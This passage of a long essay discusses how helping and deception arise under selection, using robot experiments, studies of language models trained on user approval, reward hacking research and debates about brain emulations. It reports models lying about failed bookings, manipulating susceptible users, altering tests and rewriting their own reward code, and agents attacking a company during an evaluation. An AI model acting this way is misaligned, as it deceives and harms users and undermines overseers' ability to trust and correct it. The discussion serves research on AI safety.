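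The team tested 25 combinations of relatedness and cost, with 20 separate populations for each. The examples below show four of these combinations, with *b* and *c* scaled to convenient numbers.

| *r* | *b* | *c* | *rb* − *c* | After 500 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 3 | −2 | Robots kept most food |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Robots shared most food |
| 0 | 100 | 1 | −1 | Robots kept almost all food |
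| 0.25 | 100 | 1 | 24 | Robots shared most food |

The rule correctly predicted when sharing would evolve in every combination. Where *rb* equalled *c*, robots shared about half their food, as they had at the start, and populations diverged by chance. In the third row, unrelated robots kept their food even though sharing would have given the others a hundred times what the sharer lost. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who hopes that kindness will emerge because it does so much good.

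Unrelated robots can work together when each of them benefits. Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, call this cooperation and reserve "altruism" for help that leaves the helper worse off. In one task they describe, large tokens took at least two robots to push and earned a point for all ten members of the group. When the arena held only large tokens, robots evolved to cooperate in pushing them in all 20 runs. When researchers added small tokens, which one robot could push to earn a point for itself, unrelated robots specialised in those. Related robots continued to push large tokens even though this left them worse off, according to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*.

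*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes another simulation, in which robots paired with clones evolved to help each other often. Robots paired with strangers helped less than they would have by accident, so they were avoiding it.

Relatedness doesn't guarantee helpful behaviour, though. In the simulations in *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, pairs could hunt either hares, which one hunter can catch alone, or stags, which take two. Even when every hunter was paired with its clone, populations that started out hunting hares switched to the cooperative strategy in only 4 of 30 runs. Selection can't favour cooperation until some pair happens to try it. Waibel's robots didn't have this problem because the researchers had built a sharing option into their networks, and a random network used it about half the time.

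### Language models rewarded for approval

Developers can try to give a language model a stake in users' welfare by making its reward depend on how users fare, much as relatedness gives individuals a stake in their relatives' welfare. In practice, users' approval is easier to measure than their welfare, and users can approve of responses that don't benefit them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a language model on user feedback. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers turned the ratings into a thumbs up or thumbs down, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with its new replies.

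In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, where users wanted encouragement to use drugs or steal, it learned to encourage them. Before this training, the model had behaved well in almost every setting, and its behaviour changed after only a few rounds. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, changed in the same way.

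The researchers then made most of the users in the therapy conversations harder to exploit. Only 2 per cent would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and give the others sensible advice. It makes sense that so few were enough. If *g* is the share of susceptible users, the model's average reward is

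(1 − *g*) × (reward from the others) + *g* × (reward from susceptible users).

Once the model can tell the two groups apart, it can raise either term without lowering the other. With a smaller *g*, the model trains less on susceptible users, but those users still reward the same replies.

Safeguards helped less than the researchers expected. Even when ordinary safety data made up 75 per cent of the training mix, it did little to stop the harmful therapy replies. When another model removed harmful-looking conversations from the booking data, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk people out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the trained models, and models given extra safety training sometimes scored better than the original model.

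When the researchers had the model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it's poor evidence of either a well-meaning or a malicious motive.

The study's main weakness is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues admit that one of the four settings, in which users enjoyed following harmful advice and then rated the chatbot more highly, was unrealistic. They cite a study from the same period in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that training on human ratings led models to mislead real people about factual and coding answers. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, adds that OpenAI has had to withdraw updates that made its models too flattering. These withdrawals are real-world evidence that approval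 can be a bad guide, though flattery falls well short of targeted manipulation.

Other recent evidence suggests a smaller role for ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked flattery through every saved stage of training in fully open models. The flattery appeared mainly during pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns from example replies that developers have selected, rather than during later training on people's preferences. This is compatible with the results of Williams and colleagues, since ordinary flattery may come mostly from training text, while strong enough rewards can turn a well-behaved model into one that manipulates particular people.

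### Separating the text from the reward

Williams and colleagues compared the same model before and after training, so the reward must have caused the change. The users who couldn't be exploited are a second control, since the model treated them properly after the same training. Neither comparison shows that the model could have manipulated anybody without first being trained on human writing. It had already learned from that writing how a reassuring therapist sounds and what a gullible person might say about himself, and the reward may only have changed when it used what it had learned.

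To separate the effect of human examples from that of reward, researchers would need to train two versions of a model on ordinary text and two on text with examples of human deceit removed, then reward deception in one of each pair. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model with neither influence deceives people in 2 per cent of conversations. Human examples alone raise this to 6 per cent, reward alone raises it to 10, and both together raise it to 40. Examples would then account for 4 points of the 38-point rise and reward for 8, while the other 26 would appear only when the two were combined. A large combined effect wouldn't be surprising, because a model that has read about deceit doesn't have to discover it by trial and error.

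Removing the examples would be difficult. Tice and colleagues filtered out discussion of AI, but this experiment would have to remove lies from novels, court reports and family letters while leaving enough text for the model to understand people. Pluribus and the robots avoid this difficulty because they learned without text, but they can do too little to stand in for a language model trained without such examples.

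### Cheating that spreads to other tasks

Models trained by reward also learn to cheat on tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. A programming model might alter the tests that check its code instead of fixing the code. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, monitored the written reasoning of models that cheated in its evaluations and concluded that they knew users didn't want this. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

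A larger worry is that a model rewarded for one kind of cheating will misbehave in ways nobody rewarded. Carson Denison and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training an assistant on a series of increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to the code that determined its reward, which they had never trained it to change. It rewrote the code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. The sequence of training tasks was designed to encourage this effect. Williams and colleagues found that harmful habits spread more broadly in their models, consistently carrying over from one situation to similar ones and often to quite different ones.

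The reward alone doesn't explain why misconduct spreads to situations where it was never rewarded. On the persona account, training may have led the model to play a cheat, and to imitate the other things cheats do in human writing. Alternatively, the model may have learned a general lesson that scores are easier to earn by influencing whoever assigns them. Telling the model in advance that cheating is allowed should help to distinguish these explanations, because permission changes what cheating suggests about a character, as it did with Betley's insecure code, but leaves the general lesson intact. A de novo AGI trained without any writing about people would have no human cheat to imitate, but it could still learn to influence whoever assigns its scores.

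### Deception and helping in de novo AGI

The poker and robot experiments suggest that a de novo AGI could learn to deceive people without being shown examples of deception. This could happen if its reward depended on what people did, they acted on information it controlled, and the truth would lead them to do something that lowered its reward. The experiments support the argument from instrumental convergence, at least for behaviour that is useful during training.

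How much a deceiver gains also depends on how well its audience learns. Poker opponents call more often when a player bluffs too much, which makes bluffing less profitable. As the blue light became a less reliable clue, the robots' attraction to it weakened, though it never disappeared, so they had less to gain from hiding the food. The simulated users in the booking experiment never found out that they had no ticket. If developers checked an AGI's claims against the outcome and let the result affect its reward, its situation would be more like the poker player's. It might still learn to deceive them about whatever they couldn't check.

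Helping, by contrast, requires that the system gain from the other party's success. A company might run thousands of copies of one AGI and keep training whichever version does best as a group. By analogy with Hamilton's rule, this could produce copies that make large sacrifices for one another. It wouldn't give them a reason to do the same for people, and copies that cooperated this well might be better at deceiving people. For the copies to help humans too, their reward would have to depend on how humans fare. If that were measured badly, they could learn to manipulate people, as Williams's models did.

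Behaviour that looks human needn't have a human motive. Chris Ferguson, one of the professionals who played Pluribus, said after the match that it was "really hard to pin him down". Pluribus keeps track of what its betting could reveal about its cards, as a human bluffer does, but it doesn't adapt to its opponents. If an opponent obviously called every bet, a person who bluffed to win money would stop, while Pluribus would carry on bluffing.

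Waibel's robots would make a similar mistake by sharing too widely. They couldn't recognise relatives or remember past encounters, so robots that had evolved among clones would keep sharing if researchers moved them into a group of unrelated robots, at least until selection changed them. They also couldn't detect whether another robot needed food, and if researchers disconnected the output that controlled sharing, they wouldn't look for another way to feed other robots, even though their sharing might look like kindness.

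## Whether a faithful copy would keep its character

Unlike Pluribus and the robots, which had no human motives to lose, an emulation would start with a particular person's motives. If its makers avoided serious copying errors, a kind woman's copy would at first be as kind as she was. What happened afterwards would depend largely on its owners, who could run the copy a thousand times faster than a human brain, edit it, delete it every evening or put it in charge of other people. They could also make a million copies of her and none of her gentler but slower brother. That wouldn't change any single copy's character, but it would change what copied people were like overall.

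### Hanson's economy of copies

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out how emulations, which he calls "ems", would live if they were the first cheap human-level AI. He takes the technology as given and applies fairly standard results from economics, psychology and other fields. In a 2016 review of the book, Bayesian Investor counts among the least certain of Hanson's assumptions those about how hard human intelligence is to understand. If engineers understood intelligence well enough to design it, they might never need to copy a brain.

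Hanson's main argument is that when employers can duplicate a good worker for the price of some computing, they will keep doing so until wages fall to roughly the cost of running a copy. Small differences between workers then matter a great deal. If the hardware for one copy costs $1 an hour, an owner profits from a copy whose work is worth $1.02 an hour and so makes more of it, but loses money on one whose work is worth 98 cents.

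Most emulations would therefore descend from very few people. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says they would come from the best few hundred humans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes rival clans with possibly billions of copies each. Copies would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and most would last only a few hours before ending or retiring.

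His predictions about character are more tentative. In Eth's summary, most emulations would be more patient and work-oriented than most people today, and there is at least weak evidence that they would be more law-abiding and trustworthy. By this argument, employers would have reason to make many copies of people with whatever traits were worth paying for, which might include real warmth in a nurse but also a little guile in a fundraiser.

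### Ten rounds of selection

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each of a different person, and 100 of them are slightly too willing to mislead clients. After each round, the company keeps about half of the copies and duplicates them to replace the rest. Misleading clients helps a little with sales, so a copy with the trait has a 55 per cent chance of being kept, compared with 50 per cent for a copy without it.

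Assume also that duplicates always have the trait if their source did, that no copy gains or loses it through experience, and that luck averages out. If *p*₀ is the share with the trait at the start and *w* is the ratio of the two chances, here 1.1, the share after *n* rounds is

*p*ₙ = *p*₀*w*ⁿ / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀*w*ⁿ).

After ten rounds, about 224 of the 1,000 copies would have the trait.

| Chance of staying with the trait (50% without it) | Share after 10 rounds | Share after 50 rounds |
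|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 51% | 12% | 23% |
| 55% | 22% | 93% |
| 75% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

With only 1,000 copies, chance could easily move the ten-round figure by a few percentage points. The top row shows what might happen if the company audited its sales and held complaints against the copies responsible. Kindness would spread in the same way if clients preferred kind copies.

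Nobody in this example becomes more dishonest, so interviewing each copy and comparing it with its original would reveal no change, even as the workforce became mostly people who mislead clients. This could also happen quickly. If the copies ran at 1,000 times human speed and each round lasted a month for them, ten rounds would take about seven hours.

### Caplan's docile workers

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this kind of selection would go much further than Hanson allows. In a critique on Econlib (2016), he asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve without complaint. Hanson did not find Caplan's claims about slavery credible and reviewed the research to check them.

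Caplan argues that most people wouldn't see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't treat them as human either. Humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. He thinks that, law and morality aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know how much each one can do. With emulations, they could find out by giving a few dozen copies of a worker life-or-death incentives, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless it performed as well. Caplan sees little danger of rebellion, because owners would breed emulations for docility, as farmers do with livestock. He expects a large majority to be effectively slaves with little human personality. He also thinks they wouldn't be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humans.

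Caplan's argument relies on both docility and threats, which don't fit together well. A selfless workaholic wouldn't need threatening, and a copy that worked only to avoid pain would have a strong reason to deceive its owner. Caplan could answer that owners would use threats only until they had found docile enough people to copy.

Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that owners would know so much about their workers. If a human checked on a fast copy once a day, three or four years would pass for the copy between checks. He compared this to supervising sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The copy's tasks would have to stay much the same for such checks to be useful. He expected companies that gave their emulated managers more discretion to outcompete the rest, and those managers to treat emulated employees with empathy. He was less sure that they would act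 as if they had empathy for humans.

Owners could probably use very docile copies for short, uniform jobs, which would account for many of Hanson's short-lived workers. But running a company for years without supervision takes initiative, and people with initiative may be harder to keep as slaves. A docile copy also wouldn't necessarily be kind, since it would do cruel things for a cruel owner.

### Copies that act as one body

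*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers copies that would cooperate because they wanted the same things. Shulman uses "superorganism" to mean a group of related emulations, each willing to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

Such a group would have a large economic advantage. People work much better when they are rested and interested, so an owner could save an emulation's state at its best moment, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that cared about the group might accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people already have values that would lead them to accept it. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and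 builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who believed this might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her commitments.

Deletion can also keep a copy's character the same as its original's. Copies made from one saved state start with identical loyalties, which psychological tests, staged situations and inspection of the software could reveal. If each copy works briefly and is then deleted and replaced with a fresh one, none runs long enough to change its mind.

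Shulman points out that this could make emulations either safer or more dangerous. A government could staff its police, army and civil service with billions of copies that all had the same stable values. These copies could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons, or make a dictatorship permanent. Two hostile countries could also enforce a treaty by each contributing copies to joint inspection teams. Regularly resetting the inspectors to their saved states would stop them from passing on secrets.

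Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. If a surprise attack would completely destroy an enemy but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population, individuals who valued their own lives would find the prospect appalling. Shulman argues that for a superorganism, those losses would be no worse than an ordinary day's deletions, because it could soon replace its members on captured hardware.

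In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that evolution and human organisations produce shared values mainly on small scales, within a body or a team, and much less across a species or a nation. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, so an organisation that kept returning to one template would lose those improvements. He also thought that contracts, property rights and trade could secure most of the benefits Shulman described. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson granted that copies with the same training would coordinate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

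Hanson's objection seems strong for an economy, where workers need to keep learning. It is weaker for guards and inspectors, whose employers may care more about loyalty than new ideas. Identical guards would also share any flaw. In an ordinary police force, somebody may refuse an atrocious order and persuade others to do the same. But if copies from one saved state received the same order in the same circumstances, probably nearly all or nearly none would refuse.

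### Speed, isolation and editing

Copies that live longer would have time to change. At 1,000 times human speed, a copy would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and nobody knows what a kind person would be like after three centuries. Such a copy would also find it hard to stay friends with ordinary humans, since it would wait nearly three hours for an answer that took a friend ten seconds. It could spend time with other fast copies, but its sympathies might then drift towards them, as McCluskey's comment about managers suggests.

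Owners could change a copy much more directly by editing it. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a thought experiment about Emma, an emulation that a company assembles from thousands of volunteers' brain scans. The company tricks Emma into thinking she has escaped and gives her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. Whenever she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It also exposes her to exclusion, betrayal and bereavement. At first these experiences weaken her values, so the company edits her until that reaction has mostly gone.

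Some of the edits work by causing stress or fear whenever Emma has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. The company also gives her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. Her performance falls sharply if she runs for more than a hundred subjective years (about five weeks of real time at Hanson's typical speed) without a reset. For many bureaucratic tasks, she works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday.

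Bradley and Saad's main concern is that treating a conscious being this way would be deeply wrong. Their story also shows how little "faithful copy" might mean after a company had spent years improving its product, though the story is invented and so isn't evidence that such editing would work. Emma holds her final values deeply and they feel authentic to her, so asking her whether she was sincere wouldn't reveal where they came from.

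Competition could also push owners into edits they didn't want to make. Shulman worries that firms might go out of business if they refused an alteration that made copies more productive but risked insanity or changed their values. Copies that controlled their own editing would have more reason for caution, and Eth expects them to avoid becoming agents they didn't want to be.

### What power does to people

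Gaining power might also change a copy, and researchers can study the effects of power in ordinary people. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments in which Swiss business students divided real money. Each leader alone decided how to split the money with one or three followers. The selfish option gave the leader 50 extra points but reduced the followers' combined total by 60. Some leaders also had a very selfish option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180.

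In the first experiment, 162 leaders each made a single decision. The chance of choosing a selfish option was 39 per cent for leaders with one follower and no very selfish option, about 60 per cent for those with either more followers or a very selfish option, and 78 per cent for those with both.

In the second experiment, 168 leaders each made 15 decisions. Beforehand, only about 3 per cent of participants said that a responsible leader should choose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone this. They then randomly gave some leaders two more followers and later the very selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 19 per cent of those who gained power never acted selfishly in the rounds that followed, compared with 47 per cent of those who didn't. In a simple statistical model, power had a standardised effect of 0.54 on how fast selfish choices increased,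 which is large for this kind of research. Leaders who scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power. The effect was stronger in people with more testosterone.

It is harder to say whether power changed the leaders' characters. The very selfish option tripled what a leader could gain, so it increased temptation as well as power. With three followers, each lost only 20 points instead of 60, which may have made the harm easier to excuse. A leader whose motives never changed could therefore have behaved worse at the end than at the start.

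Other research gives a mixed picture.

- Mead (2018) and colleagues looked for a change in personality. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes how they told 206 people that they had the best leadership score, but made only half of them the boss of a group task. The researchers concluded that power made people more narcissistic, though a questionnaire answered during an experiment can't show a lasting change.
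- An influential finding that power makes people worse at taking others' perspectives, which Bendahan and colleagues cite as a possible mechanism, failed in the one replication that FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records.
- Many experiments only ask people to remember having power. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, found that the effects shrink or even reverse when the memory is hard to recall.

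The broadest evidence is *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024), which combines 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Overall, making people feel powerful had no significant effect on how much they helped others. The average effect was also close to zero in the 29 results where researchers manipulated power through people's roles (−0.10 standard deviations; 95 per cent confidence interval: −0.35 to 0.15).

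Being watched seemed to matter more. Power made participants more helpful by 0.75 standard deviations when other people could see the behaviour and less helpful by 0.37 when nobody could, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. These figures come from only 10 and 13 results respectively, and for several individual studies the paper reports confidence intervals that don't match the sign of the effect. Zhu and colleagues don't list Bendahan's experiments among their studies, so they haven't tested Bendahan's result directly.

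These experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in an emulation. Leaders in Bendahan's second experiment earned about $59 on average and could do little worse than deprive a classmate of a few dollars. A copy in charge of a city's police could do far more harm, and would have years to get used to its position. Larger stakes might make it more careful or give it more to gain, and the experiments can't show which. But they give some reason not to rely on honesty tests taken before a copy has any power, or on its good behaviour while people are watching.

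Emulations would allow a much better experiment. Researchers could start two copies from the same saved state, give one power, and later take it away. If that copy became selfish while it had power but then went back to behaving like its twin, the opportunity to act selfishly probably explained most of the difference. If it stayed selfish, power would have caused a lasting change in the copy.

### Choosing whom to copy

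In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask who should be uploaded first. They expect the emulation to begin as an exact replica, then change with its own experience and probably become superintelligent, so they compare the decision to choosing a god. They want someone who dislikes conflict, cares about justice and other people's welfare, and has little interest in power. They also want the candidate to be a competent researcher who has been happy for a long time.

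Feygin and colleagues base their selection procedure partly on those used for astronauts and Human Genome Project donors. Candidates would be volunteers aged between 21 and 65. During a long training period, the team would get to know them and they would have time to withdraw. The procedure would exclude everyone working on the project and their families, who might feel pressure to volunteer and whom the team couldn't judge objectively.

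These precautions are sensible, but they may not be enough, as Bendahan's honest students suggest. A person who has never had much power may not know how she would use it. The team could add a trial in which candidates controlled something valuable and believed that nobody was checking, although even that would be a very mild version of what the copy might face.

The choice of whom to copy first might also matter less than Feygin and colleagues suppose. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to copy someone better than themselves than someone worse. He adds that market forces would presumably be a much stronger influence in Hanson's world. In the example of the 1,000 copies, starting with 50 misleading copies instead of 100 would still leave about 120 after ten rounds, more than the original 100. Careful selection would delay the trait's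 spread, but the company would still have to stop rewarding it.

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg focus more on the conditions under which emulations arrive. They think developing emulations sooner would probably be safer, because computers would be slower and the impact more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since there would then be more emulations at the start. A larger starting population might include a wider range of characters, so one bad choice would matter less.

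Computer security is the other condition they emphasise. If owners can protect their computing power, emulation looks comparatively safe, and developing it openly would make it safer. If computing power is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness may make things worse. Poor security would also weaken the protection gained by choosing carefully whom to copy. A thief could take the file of a woman chosen for her generosity, remove her reluctance to hurt people but keep her skills and persuasive manner, and run as many copies as the stolen hardware allowed.

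## Which route should come first

Whether people should try to build emulations before other kinds of AGI depends on how dangerous each route is, what each would lead to, and whether emulation could arrive early enough to matter.

### Bostrom's comparison

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers three supposed benefits of building emulations first. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he has doubts about all three.

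One argument for developing emulations first is that people might understand them better than other machines. But what we know about people would be much less useful once engineers began modifying the copies. We have a fair idea of how a good nurse treats a frightened patient, but not of how she would treat one after an upgrade that tripled her memory. Programmers could also design an AI that isn't modelled on the brain to be easy to understand.

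Emulations might also inherit human values, but Bostrom worries that a commercially useful copy could be too inaccurate to preserve them. He adds that humans often aren't very nice, so human nature may be a poor template. One reader of the study guide suggested considering elephants, which are clever and don't hunt or make war, but another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

The third supposed benefit is a slower take-off, in which machines would take longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Copied brains might be faster and more numerous than biological ones without being much cleverer, which would give people more time to respond. Bostrom isn't sure that the take-off would be slower. If it were, several competing groups might end up with powerful machines, which he thinks would be bad.

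Neuroscientists trying to emulate a brain might learn enough to build brain-inspired AGI first, which Bostrom considers the most dangerous of the three routes. As Eth explains the reasoning, such a machine would be messier than de novo AGI, so its builders would find it harder to give it the values they wanted. It also wouldn't have the compassion that a copied person might have.

Even if an emulation project succeeded, people would still face the danger of a second transition when somebody built de novo AGI, which could probably become more powerful than any emulation because the structure of the brain doesn't constrain its design. Building de novo AGI first would mean facing only one transition. Eth reads this as Bostrom's main reason for preferring de novo AGI.

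The second transition might be less abrupt than the first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over them, which would probably make it easier for them to control. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop de novo AGI without rushing to beat rivals. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that its effect on total risk is unclear.

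### Adding up two transitions

A simple sum shows what the comparison depends on. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe if people go straight to de novo AGI, *e* the chance of catastrophe from emulation, and *r* the chance of catastrophe from de novo AGI if emulations already exist. Emulation first is safer when the chance of surviving both transitions is higher than the chance of surviving one:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) > 1 − *d*, or *r* < (*d* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

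Suppose, as an illustration, that *d* is 20 per cent and *e*, the risk from emulation itself, is 5 per cent. Emulation first is then safer only if *r* is below about 15.8 per cent, so the emulations would have to remove about a fifth of the later risk. If *e* were 15 per cent, *r* would have to be below about 5.9 per cent, and the emulations would have to remove more than two thirds of the later risk.

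Nobody knows the real values. The sum also assumes that somebody will eventually build de novo AGI, and it leaves out other disasters that might happen during the wait, such as a pandemic. It mainly shows that a safe first transition isn't enough.

### Eth's reply to Bostrom

Eth agrees that the second transition would be more dangerous, but argues that emulations would make it much safer. He thinks both *e* and *r* in the sum would be low.

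He expects *e* to be low because the world already contains billions of human-level minds, and none has taken it over. The brain's tangled structure would also make an emulation hard to improve quickly, so people would probably have time to stop a dangerous one.

His case for a low *r* is mostly about who would do the work. Emulations of clever, decent people could think much faster than biological researchers. If Hanson's predictions are right, they would also be more rational and make fewer mistakes. In some plans for safe AI, a machine learns human values from people's behaviour and feedback, and fast emulations could supply far more of both. Another proposal connects an AI to a human nervous system so that the AI carries out the human's wishes. This would be easier with a virtual brain, and a fast emulation would slow the AI down less than a biological human would. Eth adds that if these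 emulations couldn't build safe de novo AGI, biological humans would be even less likely to.

That last point is persuasive if the two teams work under the same conditions, but they might not. Eth acknowledges that Hanson's economy would be more competitive than ours, and that companies racing to build de novo AGI might treat safeguards as optional. Speed would help the careless companies as much as the careful ones. The emulations' characters would matter too, since emulations that employers had selected for misleading clients would be poorly suited to teaching a machine honesty.

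Eth summarises the three routes with a curve that plots expected safety against likeness to the human brain. It combines two effects:

safety = *C* + *V*,

where *C* is how easily builders could give the machine values of their choice, and *V* is how far it has human values already because it resembles a brain. *C* falls steadily as the machine becomes more brain-like and messier. *V* stays low for most of the way, then rises steeply as the machine comes close to being a copy. The total therefore starts at a moderate level for de novo AGI, drops for brain-inspired AGI, and ends at its highest for emulation, which gives the curve the shape of a J.

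The curve illustrates an argument and doesn't plot data. Its high end depends on copying someone whose values are worth having. Language models fit the curve badly, because their design is far from the brain's but they have picked up a good deal of human character from text. If *V* can rise without the design becoming more like the brain, the curve leaves out a route that developers are already using.

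Eth recommends speeding up emulation only in ways that help it more than they help brain-inspired AGI, because a machine that is only partly brain-like would be the least safe. He suggests nanoscale neural probes, which could record activity inside a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. He thinks emulation is unlikely without them. But he expects them to advance neuroscience, which he lists as a main requirement for brain-inspired AGI, so they might help brain-inspired AGI at least as much as emulation.

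### Why partial success might be worse than none

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong (a forum where many AI safety researchers write), takes the low part of Eth's curve much more seriously. Its author thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, because the copied person could become more intelligent and find a way to stop AGI from killing everyone, but that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems would be quite bad. AI developers could then use the resulting partial emulations, which contain some of what makes human brains powerful, to build more capable machines. Even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron might count as a partial emulation.

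The author expects partial emulations to come first because some features of the brain are much harder to measure than others. Researchers would be tempted to fill the gaps with machine learning. But training a system to be useful is much easier than making it work as a human does, so these additions would make the model more capable without making it much more human. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less like one.

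The author considers two ways around the problem and finds both unpromising. A project could in theory keep its work secret until it had a complete emulation, but a project so large and slow would probably leak. Researchers could also avoid discovering how the brain learns by copying only its fixed connections, but the author doubts that the result would be much more useful than a language model.

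This adds another term to the sum. Suppose a project aiming for emulation has some chance of producing brain-inspired AGI instead, and that such an AGI would carry a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the project is safer than going straight to de novo AGI only in the cases below.

| Later risk from de novo AGI, once emulations exist | Total risk if the project produces emulations | Highest chance of getting brain-inspired AGI instead at which the project is still safer |
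|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.8% | 34% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 22% |
| 15% | 19.3% | 4% |
| 20% | 24% | None |

If emulations would halve the later risk, a project would be worth attempting only if its chance of going wrong in this way were no more than roughly one in five. The essay's author thinks a project that makes real progress is far more likely to end up partway than to finish.

In the comments, an advocate of mapping the brain's connections agreed that a project to emulate humans would probably do harm, but defended the mapping itself using Byrnes's distinction between the learning and steering subsystems. Thousands of studies have already examined how the cortex works, so a complete map would add little. Because it captures a single moment, it would also reveal more about what an animal knows than about how it learns. The steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinctive groups of neurons,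 and researchers carefully characterise only about ten a year, so at that rate they would need centuries to finish. A map could help them find the groups most relevant to compassion, which might help someone make a machine kind without making it much more intelligent.

The essay expresses doubt that this would help much with safety, and says that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build. Much depends on which parts of the brain researchers map. An emulation project would need the whole brain, including the cortex, while research into the sources of sympathy could focus on the steering subsystem.

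Another commenter argued that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are making rapid progress without them. The author replied that people who plan to use emulations assume they would have some important ability that current AI lacks. If so, the project would get that ability into a computer before it had copied a whole person, and someone else could take it. This reply is good if the purpose of an emulation is to be cleverer than existing AI, but weaker if people mainly want it for one person's judgement or values.

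Few useful ideas seem to have leaked from neuroscience into AI so far, and most of the big advances in deep learning owed little or nothing to it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo also posted on LessWrong, estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day. The calculation assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, which together give about 0.2 per cent of a year, or 0.8 days. The essay accepts that few ideas have crossed over but attributes this to neuroscience's limited progress, so an estimate based on the field's average contribution could badly understate the effect of a project that was close to success.

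Patrick Mineault and colleagues take a much more favourable view of partial progress in their 2024 roadmap, *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. They point out that people cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore the world safely and cooperate. These abilities depend on the brain's architecture and learning rules, so Mineault and colleagues suggest imitating the brain's representations and information processing, or training AI systems on recordings of brain activity. On this view, work towards emulation could make AI safer long before anyone copied a person.

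This is perhaps the best reason to do such work even if nobody finishes an emulation. I find it more convincing for abilities such as reliable perception than for kindness, because the same general architecture also produces skilled manipulators.

### When each kind of AGI might arrive

Researchers have long disagreed about emulation. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups about which kinds of research would contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Forty-six per cent of respondents who had attended conferences on AGI named whole-brain emulation, but none of those who replied from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers did. The conference attendees had probably thought more about unusual routes to AGI, but they may also have attended because they already found such routes plausible.

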